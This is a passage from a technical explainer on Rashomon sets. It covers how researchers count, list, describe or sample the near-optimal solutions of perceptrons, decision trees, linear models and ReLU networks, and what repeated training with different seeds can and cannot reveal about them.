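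El Alaoui and Gamarnik believe that no polynomial-time algorithm can sample fairly, even outside these two classes, but proving this would separate P from #P, which is far beyond current methods. They rule out the usual random walk, which moves between solutions by flipping a weight, because the solutions aren't connected. Simulated annealing could cross the gaps because it temporarily accepts violated conditions, but they expect it to take exponential time and leave the question open.

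The theorem is also limited to random data, binary weights, a single unit and large n, so it doesn't show that fair sampling is impossible for ordinary networks. Which solutions gradient descent reaches in ordinary networks is a separate, empirical question.

Solutions can be easy to count but hard to sample without contradicting the theorem of Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani, because building a sampler from counts takes a series of them. By symmetry, exactly half the solutions have x₁ = 1. The next steps require the number of solutions with x₁ and x₂ fixed, then with x₁, x₂ and x₃ fixed, and so on. Each fixed weight shifts the allowed range of every condition by an amount that depends on the data, so the smaller problems are no longer symmetric perceptrons, and the formula for the expected number of solutions doesn't apply to them.

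### Later results on finding and sampling

El Alaoui and Gamarnik left open whether a stable algorithm could find even one isolated solution, with or without sampling fairly. *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (2026) gives a largely negative answer. *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for online algorithms, which must commit to each choice as the data arrive.

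*Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* (2026) extends this account to the ordinary binary perceptron by proving that the solutions in clusters almost always make up at most a fraction e^(−c√n) of the total, for some positive constant c. Together with another 2026 theorem, this implies that some algorithms end in this rare set with probability tending to 1 as n grows. It is still unknown whether fast algorithms stop working at exactly the density where the well-connected clusters disappear.

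In the ordinary binary perceptron (κ = 0), solutions may still exist at densities where fast algorithms can no longer find them. *Binary perceptron computational gap* (Stojnic, 2025) estimates the density at which fast algorithms stop working, but its method does not prove that the problem is hard beyond that point.

| Constraint density α | Result |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.005 | An algorithm by Kim and Roche (1998) provably finds a solution |
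| Up to 0.1 | Li and colleagues' algorithm provably finds a solution |
| Up to about 0.75–0.77 | The best algorithms succeed in practice |
| About 0.776 | Stojnic's estimate of the limit for fast algorithms |
| Up to about 0.833 | Solutions exist |

The symmetric perceptron also has a range of densities where solutions exist but certain algorithms can't find them, as *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I* (2026) recounts. The main tool for proving this is the overlap gap property, which in its simplest form means two solutions can be close together or far apart, but never at distances in between. A stable algorithm's output changes gradually as the data does, so it can't jump across the gap. *Strong Low Degree Hardness for Stable Local Optima in Spin Glasses* (2025) extends the hardness result to algorithms that compute polynomials in the data with degree growing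 more slowly than n/log n.

However, fast algorithms can still solve some problems that have an overlap gap. Stojnic cites a shortest-path problem as an example.

Continuous weights can make fair sampling possible. In *Sampling Through Algorithmic Diffusion in Non-Convex Perceptron Problems*, Straziota, Demyanenko and colleagues (2025) studied a sampler that starts with a vector of pure noise and gradually turns it into a solution. At each step, it uses message passing to estimate the average of all solutions compatible with the current noisy vector, then moves the vector towards that average. They analysed the sampler with the replica method, so their results are predictions for very large n and not theorems.

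They first studied a perceptron whose weights are real numbers with squares that add up to n, and allowed each example to be slightly on the wrong side of the boundary. This makes the solution set non-convex, but the sampler still draws from it almost uniformly until it fails at the density where the theory predicts that the set breaks into separate clusters. In this model, fair sampling fails because the set fragments, not merely because it is non-convex. For the ordinary binary perceptron, they found that the sampler fails at every density.

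Straziota and colleagues also tried to make the binary case easier by giving some weight settings a higher probability than others. At low densities, the sampler worked for a distribution that favoured dense regions of solutions but did not strictly require every example to be correct. Making that distribution satisfy nearly all the conditions confined it to a much smaller part of the space, and the sampler failed again when they required every condition to hold.

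## Models whose near-optimal sets can be listed

For several kinds of model, researchers can list every near-optimal solution or describe the whole set exactly. Some of these sets are infinite, and for some of these models even finding the best solution is NP-hard. These methods all depend on some structure in the model that lets a computer rule out or summarise huge numbers of candidates at once.

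### Decision trees

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input and makes a prediction at the end of each branch, called a leaf. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) scores a tree by its share of wrong predictions on the training data plus a penalty λ for each leaf. With λ = 0.01, an extra leaf improves the score only if it corrects more than 1% of the training examples. The paper's algorithm, TreeFARMS, finds every tree whose score is within a chosen percentage of the best.

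TreeFARMS builds trees piece by piece. At any point some leaves are final and others may still split. The mistakes in the final leaves can't be undone, so the score of every completed version is at least

(share of examples that the final leaves get wrong) + λ × (number of leaves so far)

Suppose the best tree scores 0.20 and the tolerance is 10%, so the threshold is 0.22. If a partial tree has four leaves and its final leaves already get 19% of the examples wrong, every completion scores at least 0.23. TreeFARMS can discard all of these completions without examining them.

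Two refinements make the bound tighter. If several examples have identical features but different labels, any tree must get the minority wrong, so the bound can include those mistakes even in leaves that may still be split. And if one more leaf would push the bound over the threshold, the search doesn't need to try further splits. Xin and colleagues also had to switch off two shortcuts in the optimiser they started from, because they can discard near-optimal trees, though they are safe when searching only for the best one.

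There can still be too many surviving trees to write out separately. But there are only about as many different scores as training examples, so many subtrees share a score. TreeFARMS groups subtrees that handle the same examples and have the same score. If a split has 1,000 equally good subtrees on the left and 1,000 on the right, one link between the two groups represents a million trees.

On the small Monk2 benchmark, TreeFARMS found about 10⁸ trees in 46 seconds. In the same time, a standard Bayesian method for sampling trees found 488 distinct trees. Other methods, which retrained on random subsets of the data, found about 20,000, most of them outside the near-optimal set. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending, looser settings gave 10¹² trees. These were too many to fit in memory, but the grouped storage still allows uniform sampling.

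With the full set of near-optimal models, it is simple to check whether they all share a behaviour, which a search that stopped early could not establish. Xin and colleagues computed how much every near-optimal tree relied on each feature in a survey on whether people would accept a coupon for a bar. Two features that record how often a person goes to bars were the most important in every tree.

Finding the best decision tree is NP-hard, but manageable with few features and small trees. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that lists the near-optimal trees from best to worst, up to a hundred times faster than TreeFARMS. If the search stops early, the trees it has already listed are still the best ones.

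### Faster lists with gaps

*From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish et al., 2026) introduces PRAXIS, which is much faster but only approximates the set. For each possible split, it quickly builds one reasonably good subtree on each side. If the combined score of the two subtrees is over the threshold, it discards the split.

This is riskier than the bound in TreeFARMS, which assumes the best case for every unfinished leaf, because the quick method may miss a better subtree that would have brought the total under the threshold. PRAXIS corrects some of these errors by searching one side again with a looser limit whenever the other side turns out better than expected. Every tree it returns can be checked against the threshold, but it may miss some trees in the set.

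Heile and colleagues compared its output with exact lists for 22 datasets, using trees of depth up to five and a tolerance of 3%. With λ = 0.02, it recovered every tree on 20 datasets and averaged at least 99.4% recovery on the other two. With λ = 0.005, the lowest average recovery was 98.4%. The table gives its time and peak memory at λ = 0.02, with a limit of 90 hours and 200 GB.

| Dataset | Examples | Features | PRAXIS | Arslan and colleagues' method | TreeFARMS |
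|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4,966 | 44 | 0.09 s, 130 MB | 7.2 s, 164 MB | 65 s, 3.7 GB |
| Diabetes | 253,680 | 33 | 0.8 s, 292 MB | 11 min, 1.1 GB | 9 min, 28 GB |
| Churn | 5,000 | 472 | 35 s, 279 MB | 34 hours, 22 GB | did not finish |
| Higgs | 11,000,000 | 84 | 40 min, 22 GB | did not finish | did not finish |

Nobody can check the recovery rate on datasets like Higgs, where no exact method finishes. Even a 99% complete list can't prove that a behaviour is forced, because the exceptions may be among the missing trees. The missing trees contain branches on which the quick method does badly, so they aren't a random sample and may well differ from the rest in other ways.

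Similar pruning works for rule sets, which predict "yes" if an input matches any of several rules. Adding a rule cannot remove a false positive, so the current false positives plus a penalty for each rule give a lower bound for every larger set that contains the same rules. Ciaperoni, Xiao and Gionis (2024), in *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models*, note that listing all near-optimal rule sets is #P-hard, but they explore collections of up to 10⁸ rule sets. They sample larger collections nearly uniformly, using the random-bucket technique that Baluta and colleagues used for counting.

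A neural network with finite-precision weights also has a finite number of settings, but no comparable bound. In the two-unit network that must output 1 at x = 1, a search might first fix a₁ = 5 and w₁ = 1. The first unit alone then outputs 5, but a₂ = −4 and w₂ = 1 bring the total back to 1. The second unit can compensate for any choice of the first unit's weights, so the search can't discard anything until it has chosen nearly all the weights. Limiting the size of the weights would allow some pruning, but probably not much while many weights are still unchosen.

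### Linear models and the ellipsoid

The near-optimal weights of a linear model form an infinite set, so no list can contain them all, but one centre and one matrix describe them exactly. Let X be a table with one row of inputs per example, y the list of targets and w the weights. The loss is

L̂(w) = (1/n)‖Xw − y‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squares. At the best weights ŵ the slope is zero, which means Xᵀ(Xŵ − y) = 0. If we write w = ŵ + u and expand the square, the terms linear in u therefore vanish, leaving

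L̂(ŵ + u) = L̂* + uᵀAu, with A = XᵀX/n

So the near-optimal set is

R(ε) = {w : (w − ŵ)ᵀA(w − ŵ) ≤ ε}

This is an ellipsoid centred at ŵ, long in the directions where the data barely constrain the weights. It also gives the range of predictions at any new input x directly:

x·ŵ ± √(ε·xᵀA⁻¹x)

Suppose a model has two uncorrelated inputs whose average squares are 1 and 0.01, and both best weights are 0.5. At ε = 0.01, the first weight can range from 0.4 to 0.6 and the second from −0.5 to 1.5. Increasing the first input therefore raises the prediction in every near-optimal model, while increasing the second raises it in some and lowers it in others. If there are more weights than examples, A has no inverse and the ellipsoid is infinitely long in some directions. It still describes the near-optimal set exactly, and it shows which predictions the data do not constrain at all.

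Logistic regression, the standard linear model for classification, has a convex loss that isn't quadratic. Near the minimum w*, it is approximately

L̂(w*) + ½(w − w*)ᵀH(w − w*)

where the matrix H, called the Hessian, records how the loss curves. This again gives an ellipsoid, but only an approximate one. For example, suppose there is one weight and every input is 1, with half of the examples labelled 1 and the other half 0. At ε = 0.02 the approximation allows weights up to 0.400 from the centre, and the true limit is 0.401. At ε = 0.5 the figures are 2 and 2.17.

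### Freezing every layer but the last

The final layer of most neural network classifiers is a logistic regression on the features that the earlier layers compute. If the earlier layers stay fixed, the ellipsoid applies to the final layer's weights. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, use this approach for image classifiers that compare parts of an image with learned examples called prototypes. Such a classifier might label a bird a cardinal because part of it resembles a cardinal's crest in a training photograph. Donnelly and colleagues describe the full near-optimal set as intractable, so they train one network, freeze its feature extractor and prototypes, and study only the weights that turn similarity scores into a class.

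With 200 classes and ten prototypes per class, the last layer has 400,000 weights, so H has 160 billion entries. To shrink it, Donnelly and colleagues let each prototype count only towards its own class, which leaves 2,000 weights and four million entries, or 16 megabytes at 32 bits each. (They report a reduction from 5.12 terabytes to 128 megabytes, but those figures match the number of bits, not bytes.) Computing the ellipsoid took less than 20 minutes for each of 18 combinations of dataset and feature extractor.

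A user who distrusts a prototype can then ask for a model without it. This means setting its weight to zero, which cuts the ellipsoid with a flat plane. The cut is another ellipsoid of good models, and the other weights adjust to compensate. When Donnelly and colleagues removed one prototype from a bird classifier, the weight on another roughly doubled. If the plane misses the ellipsoid, no model in it can do without that prototype. For prototype j with best weight w*_j, this happens when

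|w*_j| > √(2ε·(H⁻¹)_jj)

But this shows only that the prototype is necessary given the frozen features. A network with a different feature extractor might not need it. The ellipsoid in the example above covers 2,000 weights, while ResNet-50, one of the feature extractors used in the experiments, has about 23 million.

Freezing the hidden weights can exclude solutions that behave differently, as the two-unit network shows. If we freeze w₁ = w₂ = 1, the network computes (a₁ + a₂)·max(0, x), and fitting f(1) = 1 requires a₁ + a₂ = 1, so every solution has f(−1) = 0. If w₂ can also change, f(−1) can take any value. Members of a last-layer set with a low enough loss also belong to the full near-optimal set, so they can show that a behaviour is optional, but they can't show that it is forced.

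### An exact description for two-layer ReLU networks

With enough hidden units and a penalty on large weights, a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs has an exact convex reformulation, in which every weight can vary. Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, minimise half the total squared error plus β/2 times the sum of all squared weights. This penalty is called weight decay. The conversion has four steps:

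1. **List the activation patterns.** A pattern records which training examples make a unit active. As in Arora and colleagues' exhaustive search, fixing it makes the unit's training outputs linear in its incoming weights u.
2. **Combine each unit's weights.** If its outgoing weight is a, only the vector v = |a|u and the sign of a affect the function. Weight decay is smallest when u has length |a|, and the unit's penalty is then β‖v‖, where ‖v‖ is the length of v.
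3. **Merge similar units.** Two units with the same pattern and sign can be replaced by one whose vector is the sum of theirs. The outputs on the training data stay the same, and the penalty doesn't increase.
4. **Solve one problem for all patterns.** Give each pattern two vectors, one for each sign, and require each vector to produce its pattern. The outputs are now linear in the vectors, and the constraints and penalty are convex, so the whole problem is convex.

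The single convex problem includes each pattern once, whereas Arora and colleagues' search tries every combination of patterns across the units. The conversion requires a width of at least m*, which depends on the data and is at most n + 1. In a narrower network, the convex problem's solution may need more units than are available.

Mishkin and Pilanci (2023), in *Optimal Sets and Solution Paths of ReLU Networks*, go on to describe every optimal network, apart from reordering units or splitting one into several that point the same way. All optimal solutions of the convex problem give the same outputs on the training data. They also agree on the direction of the vector for each pattern. If two solutions used different directions, their average would fit the data equally well with a shorter vector, and so a smaller penalty, which contradicts their being optimal. Only the lengths α_i ≥ 0 can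 vary, and they must satisfy

Σ α_i·c_i = ŷ

where ŷ is the shared list of outputs and c_i is what pattern i's unit contributes to it per unit of length. These linear conditions describe a shape with flat faces, called a polytope. Translating it back into network weights bends it into a curved surface, but the description stays exact.

This description can show whether an output is forced at ε = 0. The output at any new input is also linear in the lengths α_i. So when the network has at least n hidden units, two linear programs give the smallest and largest values of that output over all optimal networks. If the vectors c_i that can appear in a solution are linearly independent, the lengths are unique and every optimal network computes the same function.

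Otherwise the optimal networks can differ greatly. Mishkin and Pilanci searched the optimal sets for ten small datasets and compared the test accuracy of the networks they found. On four datasets, the best and worst networks differed by at least 20 percentage points. On one of these, about colic in horses, accuracy ranged from 59% to 85%. They found some of the best networks by searching directly for low test error, so these figures describe the range within the optimal set and don't indicate what ordinary training would achieve.

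The theorem applies only to exact optima with β > 0. In the two-unit network with the single requirement f(1) = 1, a unit that responds only to negative inputs adds a penalty without improving the fit, so every optimal network has f(−1) = 0. Without weight decay, f(−1) could be anything. Even with weight decay, a network with f(−1) = t adds only β|t| to the penalty, so at tolerance ε, f(−1) can be anywhere from −ε/β to ε/β. With β = 0.001 and ε = 0.01, that range is −10 to 10. At a positive tolerance, units with the same pattern can also point in different directions, and merging them may change the network's output on new inputs.

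The main cost is the number of patterns, which is at most

P ≤ 2·[C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, r−1)]

Here C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n − 1, and r is the rank of the data, the number of independent directions in which the inputs vary. For 1,000 examples, the limit is 2,000 patterns at r = 2, about a million at r = 3 and about 5 × 10²¹ at r = 10. For CIFAR-10, the limit is roughly 10^5,000. Pilanci and Ergen show that the running time is polynomial in n when the rank is fixed, and point out that the exponential growth with dimension is unavoidable unless P = NP.

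Using a random sample of the patterns makes the problem smaller, but its solutions are then only guaranteed to be stationary points of the original loss, where the gradient is zero. Adding layers to the network also makes the problem larger. *Implicit Convex Regularizers of CNN Architectures* (2020) gives a similar reformulation for certain three-layer convolutional networks. It has variables for each pair of patterns, one from each of two layers, so the number of pairs is the product of the two layers' pattern counts.

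### What is missing for deep networks

Deep networks lack the structure that makes the other cases manageable. Fixing some of their weights gives no strong bound on the final loss, and their loss is not convex unless most of the layers are frozen. The convex reformulation makes the problem convex for two-layer networks, but it has far too many patterns for data with thousands of dimensions. Worst-case hardness doesn't explain why researchers can list near-optimal trees but not near-optimal deep networks, since finding the best tree is also NP-hard.

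An infinite set can have a short exact description, as the ellipsoid does, and so can a curved one, as with two-layer ReLU networks. The size and shape of a deep network's near-optimal set therefore don't prove that it has no usable description. Hardness theorems show that, unless P = NP, no fast general method can produce a description that lets us quickly check whether any weights reach a given loss. A particular trained network and its data may still have a short description, but nobody knows a tractable one for deep networks of practical size.

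## What repeated training with different seeds samples

Since nobody can list the near-optimal set of a deep network, researchers usually train the same network many times with different random seeds and study the results. These networks are a sample of what one training procedure produces, not of the near-optimal set, and some near-optimal networks may never turn up however many times the procedure runs.

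### The training distribution over solutions

A training procedure includes an optimiser, a learning rate, a rule for drawing the starting weights and a rule for when to stop. Let s stand for all the random choices in one run, and A(s) for the weights where that run ends. The training distribution over solutions gives each region B of parameter space the probability

T(B) = P(A(s) is in B)

The near-optimal set R(ε) depends only on the loss, the data, the architecture and ε, whereas T depends on every detail of the training procedure. T can be zero for a region that lies entirely inside R(ε).

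The two-unit network with the single requirement f(1) = 1 shows how this happens. A unit with a negative w is inactive at x = 1, so it has no effect on the loss and gradient descent never changes its weights. Its contribution to f(−1) therefore keeps its starting value, a|w|. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, this contribution has a standard deviation of only 0.01. A thousand successful runs with small steps then have about a 99% chance of all ending with f(−1) between −0.1 and 0.1, even though near-optimal solutions can have any value of f(−1). With a standard deviation of 1 instead, about a fifth of the successful runs with an inactive unit end with f(−1) below −1 or above 1.

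D'Amour and colleagues describe the same effect in a standard model of an epidemic. The model has a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D, but early case counts determine only the growth rate β − 1/D. For example, β = 0.5 per day with D = 10 days and β = 0.9 per day with D = 2 days both give a growth rate of 0.4 per day. The share of the population that is infectious at the peak is 48% in the first case and 12% in the second. When they fitted the model by gradient descent, the forecasts depended on the starting value of D, and changing the distribution of starting values changed the distribution of forecasts.

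Researchers often call a collection of trained networks an empirical Rashomon set. According to *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning*, the most common way to build one is to train from scratch with new random weights, reject any network that misses the performance threshold, and repeat until m networks remain. This gives a sample from T, restricted to the networks that pass. The threshold often applies to accuracy on held-out examples instead of training loss, so it may not select exactly the members of R(ε).

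### What n runs can establish

Suppose none of n independent runs shows some property, such as a particular wrong answer. If the property has probability p under the training procedure, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives a 95% upper limit on p:

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is about 3/n, the same limit as for fair draws from the near-optimal set, but here it applies to a probability under T rather than a share of the set's volume.

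| Independent runs without the property | 95% upper limit on its probability |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |

The runs must vary independently in every factor that could produce the property. If fifty runs all fine-tune the same pretrained network (continue its training on a narrower task), the 5.8% limit applies only to fine-tuning that network. Runs that start from a different pretrained network might all show the property.

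A related question is how much of the training distribution the runs have covered. The Good–Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, answers this with the share of runs whose outcome appeared exactly once. To see why, let outcome j have probability p_j. The expected number of outcomes that appear once in n runs is

Σ n·p_j·(1 − p_j)^(n−1)

Dividing by n gives Σ p_j·(1 − p_j)^(n−1), the expected total probability of the outcomes that n − 1 runs would miss.

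If fifty runs give fifty distinct outcomes, the estimated total probability of the outcomes not yet seen is 100%. The runs then provide no evidence that they have covered any appreciable part of the distribution of training outcomes. This always happens if an outcome is defined as an exact setting of the weights, since two runs practically never end at the same one.

The estimate can be lower when outcomes are defined more coarsely. Breiman's 100 small networks ended at 32 distinct minima, so at most 31 of these were reached only once, and the estimate is at most 31%. If the outcome is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and 49 of 50 networks output yes, the estimate is 2%. That estimate applies only to that question, and the same 50 networks could differ on thousands of others.

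Neither statistic shows whether there are solutions that the training procedure cannot produce. If a property has probability zero under T, every run should be expected to lack it, however many runs there are, but some network in R(ε) may still have it.

### Differences that seeds reveal

If two networks meet the same loss threshold but differ in some behaviour, meeting the threshold does not require that behaviour, even if the two are unrepresentative of such networks.

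In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues found many such differences among 50 ResNet-50 image classifiers that they trained on the ImageNet photographs, changing only the random seed. Average accuracy on held-out photographs was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on the distorted ones. On average, two of the networks disagreed on 16% of the ordinary photographs and on 51% of a set that shows familiar objects in unusual settings.

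They also studied BERT, an early language model, by pretraining it five times and fine-tuning each result 20 times. One task was to score how similar two sentences are. On the standard test, the 100 networks' scores had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. But the networks differed widely in how strongly they associated professions with gender. The correlation between these associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Strong reliance on gender was therefore not necessary for good performance.

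In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on individual patients. They trained 50 networks for each combination of five medical imaging datasets and four architectures. Every network started from the same weights pretrained on ImageNet, except for a new random last layer, and training could change all the weights. They trained another 500 networks to compare model sizes, for a total of 1,500.

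Even this small source of randomness changed many diagnoses. The share of images on which the 50 networks did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one architecture on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasounds. Accuracy varied by up to 16 points within a group of 50, yet a statistical test distinguished only two of the 1,000 networks in the main experiments from the best in their group. Such a test can miss real differences, especially when the test set is small, so some of the disagreement may come from networks that are worse.

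Lockfisch and colleagues also found images that all 50 networks misclassified in the same way. This suggests that fewer than about 6% of further runs would classify such an image differently. But all 50 networks started from the same pretrained weights, and different pretraining might remove the error, so the result doesn't show that the error is unavoidable.

Apicella and colleagues separated the effects of starting weights, data order and dropout, which switches off random units during training. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy was about 86% to 87% in every pool of 100 networks, with a standard deviation of at most half a percentage point. But at the looser tolerances, at least two near-optimal networks disagreed on up to about half of the test images. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing photographs, the figure was usually below 20%. Adding networks to a pool can only raise these percentages,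 so they are lower limits on the disagreement within the full near-optimal set.

On the three non-image datasets, pools made by varying all three sources behaved much like pools made by varying only the starting weights. The starting weights also had the largest effect on which inputs the networks relied on, even when two networks made the same prediction. The differences between sources were smaller for images. An earlier study of image classifiers, *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019), also found that starting weights mattered more than data order. In that study, fixing both did not always reproduce a network, because small differences in GPU arithmetic still led to different predictions.

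*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public collection of repeated language-model pretraining runs in these comparisons. It contains ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. The seed changed both the starting weights and how documents were combined into training sequences, so the runs did not minimise exactly the same training loss.

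Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was mostly consistent across seeds, but individual answers varied. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each run's answers with those of one reference run using Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On two science tests, κ peaked at about 0.7 early in training, then settled at about 0.5. If chance agreement is 25%, as with random guesses among four options, a κ of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. Some disagreement may come from guessing, since small models do poorly on many questions.

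Two of the ten runs at 410 million weights were outliers, with unusual accuracy and sudden spikes in training loss. None of the 40 smaller runs was an outlier by the same test. Two cases in ten give a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 56% for the probability of such a run. A team that trained only one model of this size could easily have missed the problem or mistaken it for normal behaviour.

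### Solutions that seeds miss

Changing the starting weights in a way that random seeds never would can lead training to very different solutions. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, showed this with a two-stage experiment:

1. Make several copies of each training image, blank out random pixels, and give every copy a random label. Train a network from ordinary random weights until it fits these labels.
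2. Use the resulting weights as the starting point for training on the original images with their correct labels.

With plain stochastic gradient descent, a ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10 reached 100% training accuracy but only 56.0% test accuracy. The same network started from ordinary random weights also reached 100% training accuracy, but with 84.8% test accuracy. If the loss is the share of training images a network gets wrong, both solutions belong to R(0).

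The 28.8-point gap is about 150 times the standard deviation of test accuracy across random starts, which was about 0.2 points. Repeating the ordinary training procedure would not reveal that such bad solutions exist. Yet the bad solution was slightly closer to the original random weights than the good one was, at distances of 0.88 and 0.95 relative to the size of the final weights.

The two-unit network illustrates what happened. If training starts with a₂ = 100 and w₂ = −1, the second unit makes f(−1) equal to 100, and fitting f(1) = 1 never corrects it. In the image classifiers, the second stage likewise changed the weights only a little, which Liu and colleagues interpret as just enough to fit the correct labels.

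The bad starting point mattered much less when training included the common additions of weight decay, data augmentation (randomly cropped and flipped images) and momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. The table gives average test accuracy over five runs. Training accuracy was at least 99.99% in every case.

| Training on the correct labels | From random weights | From weights fitted to random labels |
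|---|---|---|
| Plain stochastic gradient descent | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With all three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Weight decay and data augmentation change the training objective, so the bad solutions may no longer be near-optimal. Momentum does not change the objective, so the network with 56.0% test accuracy, which fits the training data perfectly, is still near-optimal. Training with momentum reaches a different solution, however, so a seed ensemble trained this way misses the bad solutions.

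Bad solutions that need a specially prepared starting point may not matter to someone who only wants a good classifier, but they show that the training objective does not guarantee good test accuracy. A ResNet-18 can fit the CIFAR-10 training set perfectly and still have poor test accuracy, even though every ordinary run does well on the test set. Similarly, the fast algorithms for the binary perceptron found only a rare kind of solution, which did not represent the rest.

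Agreement between seeds is also hard to interpret. Fort and colleagues give a formula for how often two classifiers would disagree if their errors were unrelated. With C classes and the same accuracy a for both, it is

2a(1 − a) + (1 − a)²·(C − 2)/(C − 1)

For D'Amour and colleagues' ResNet-50 networks, which were 75.9% accurate on 1,000 classes, this gives about 42%, but the actual figure was 16%. Independently trained networks therefore share many of their errors. Some of these errors may occur because the images are ambiguous or mislabelled, so any good network would be likely to misclassify them. Others may come from the training procedure, and we can't distinguish the two kinds by running it again.

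### Ways to widen the sample

Training one network and then making small changes to it produces more networks with little extra computation. Fort and colleagues compared several such methods with independent training. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. For each method, they measured how far the predicted probabilities of five networks spread around their average. A score of zero means that all five gave the same probabilities.

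| How they obtained the networks | Spread of predictions |
|---|---|
| Independent runs | 0.384 |
| Steps in random directions from one trained network | 0.155 |
| Different moments in one training run | 0.153 |
| Random draws that follow the main directions of recent weight changes | 0.087 |
| Random draws that vary each weight separately | 0.034 |

The networks around a single run can be far apart in parameter space but still make similar predictions. Fort and colleagues also tested a method that periodically raises the learning rate during one run so that training can move to a new region. The networks it produced were still significantly less varied than independently trained ones.

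Changing the optimiser reaches solutions that new seeds don't. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, adding momentum to training from random starts raised test accuracy by 4.4 points, while the standard deviation across seeds was about 0.2 points with either method. Fifty more runs of one method would therefore probably not produce a network typical of the other. Mixing optimisers broadens the training distribution, but the 3/n rule then applies only to that mixture.

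A more direct approach is to reward networks for differing from each other. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, did this for image classifiers that first predict human-readable concepts, such as "stripes" or "paws", and then use them to choose a class. They trained ten classifiers together, with a penalty whenever two of them predicted similar concepts for the same image. To compare methods, they listed the ten most important concepts for each near-optimal classifier and counted how many different concepts appeared in total:

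| Method | CIFAR-10 | Animals with Attributes 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout left on after training | 14 | 19 |
| Penalty on similar final predictions | 19 | 33 |
| Independent random seeds | 36 | 43 |
| Penalty on similar concepts | 61 | 59 |

On two other datasets, one of birds and one of skin lesions, dropout produced no classifier within the tolerance at all.

These results show that classifiers trained from different seeds can share a property that the task doesn't require. Feng and colleagues compared how classifiers represented bobcats and leopards. Those trained independently from different seeds had an average similarity of 0.85, where 1 means that the concept predictions point in exactly the same direction. Those trained with the penalty had a similarity of 0.16 and were slightly more accurate on both animals. Someone who saw only the independently trained classifiers might have concluded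 that the task requires using the concepts in one particular way.

In another test on photographs of faces, the ten classifiers had similar accuracy, but the gap between two groups in how often each classifier correctly detected wavy hair ranged from 0.1 to 5.9 percentage points. A classifier could therefore reach similar accuracy without a large gap.

However, the penalty produces only the kind of variety it rewards. The ten classifiers also shared a frozen pretrained network and differed only in small added modules and their final layers, so the method could not reach solutions that need different pretrained features. The classifiers are not independent draws, because each one's training depends on the other nine, so neither the 3/n rule nor the Good–Turing estimate can be applied to them as if they were separate runs. Diversity penalties can therefore reveal more optional behaviours than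 changing the seed does, but they do not measure how much of the near-optimal set remains unexplored.

### The cost of more runs

Training M independent networks takes M times the computation and storage of training one. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) reports that M = 5 is common in practice, with diminishing returns beyond it. Stopping at five makes sense for averaging the networks' predictions, but not for finding rare behaviours, because a behaviour that appears in 10% of runs has a 59% chance of being absent from all five.

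Lowering the 95% confidence limit to 1% takes 299 runs, and lowering it to one in a million takes about three million runs. If one training run costs $100 million, 299 runs cost almost $30 billion.

Van der Wal and colleagues trained no models larger than 410 million weights because of the computation required. They mention one larger effort, in which Madaan and colleagues trained ten 7-billion-weight models on 210 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) each but did not release the intermediate versions. By the usual estimate of six arithmetic operations per weight per token, each of those runs took about 12 times as much computation as training a 410-million-weight model on 300 billion tokens. A behaviour that appears in none of ten runs could still have a probability of up to 26%, at 95% confidence.

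Repeating only the fine-tuning takes much less compute, but it misses differences that arise in pretraining. In D'Amour and colleagues' BERT experiment, the strength of a model's gender associations depended systematically on which of five pretrained networks it was fine-tuned from. For a property that pretraining determines, their 100 models therefore count as only five independent runs. If none of the models had the property, the probability that a new pretraining run would produce it could still be as high as 45%.

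## Measuring the volume around a trained network

Researchers can estimate how much of parameter space behaves like a given trained network, which seed ensembles don't show. They estimate the chance that weights drawn at random from a fixed prior would land close enough to the network to behave almost the same way. They can do this for networks with millions of weights, but the estimates may be wrong by enormous factors.

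### Three regions called a basin

Physicists use volume to count minima they can't list. A minimum's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a descent leads to that minimum. *Perspective* (2017), a review of such methods, gives the number of minima as the total volume divided by the mean basin volume.

Random starting points land in large basins more often than in small ones, so averaging the volumes of the basins they land in overestimates the mean basin volume. Suppose a space of volume 1 has one basin of volume 0.5 and five of volume 0.1. The true mean is 1/6, which correctly gives six minima. The average over random starting points is 0.3, which gives only 3.3 minima. Averaging 1/volume over the starting points instead corrects the error and gives six.

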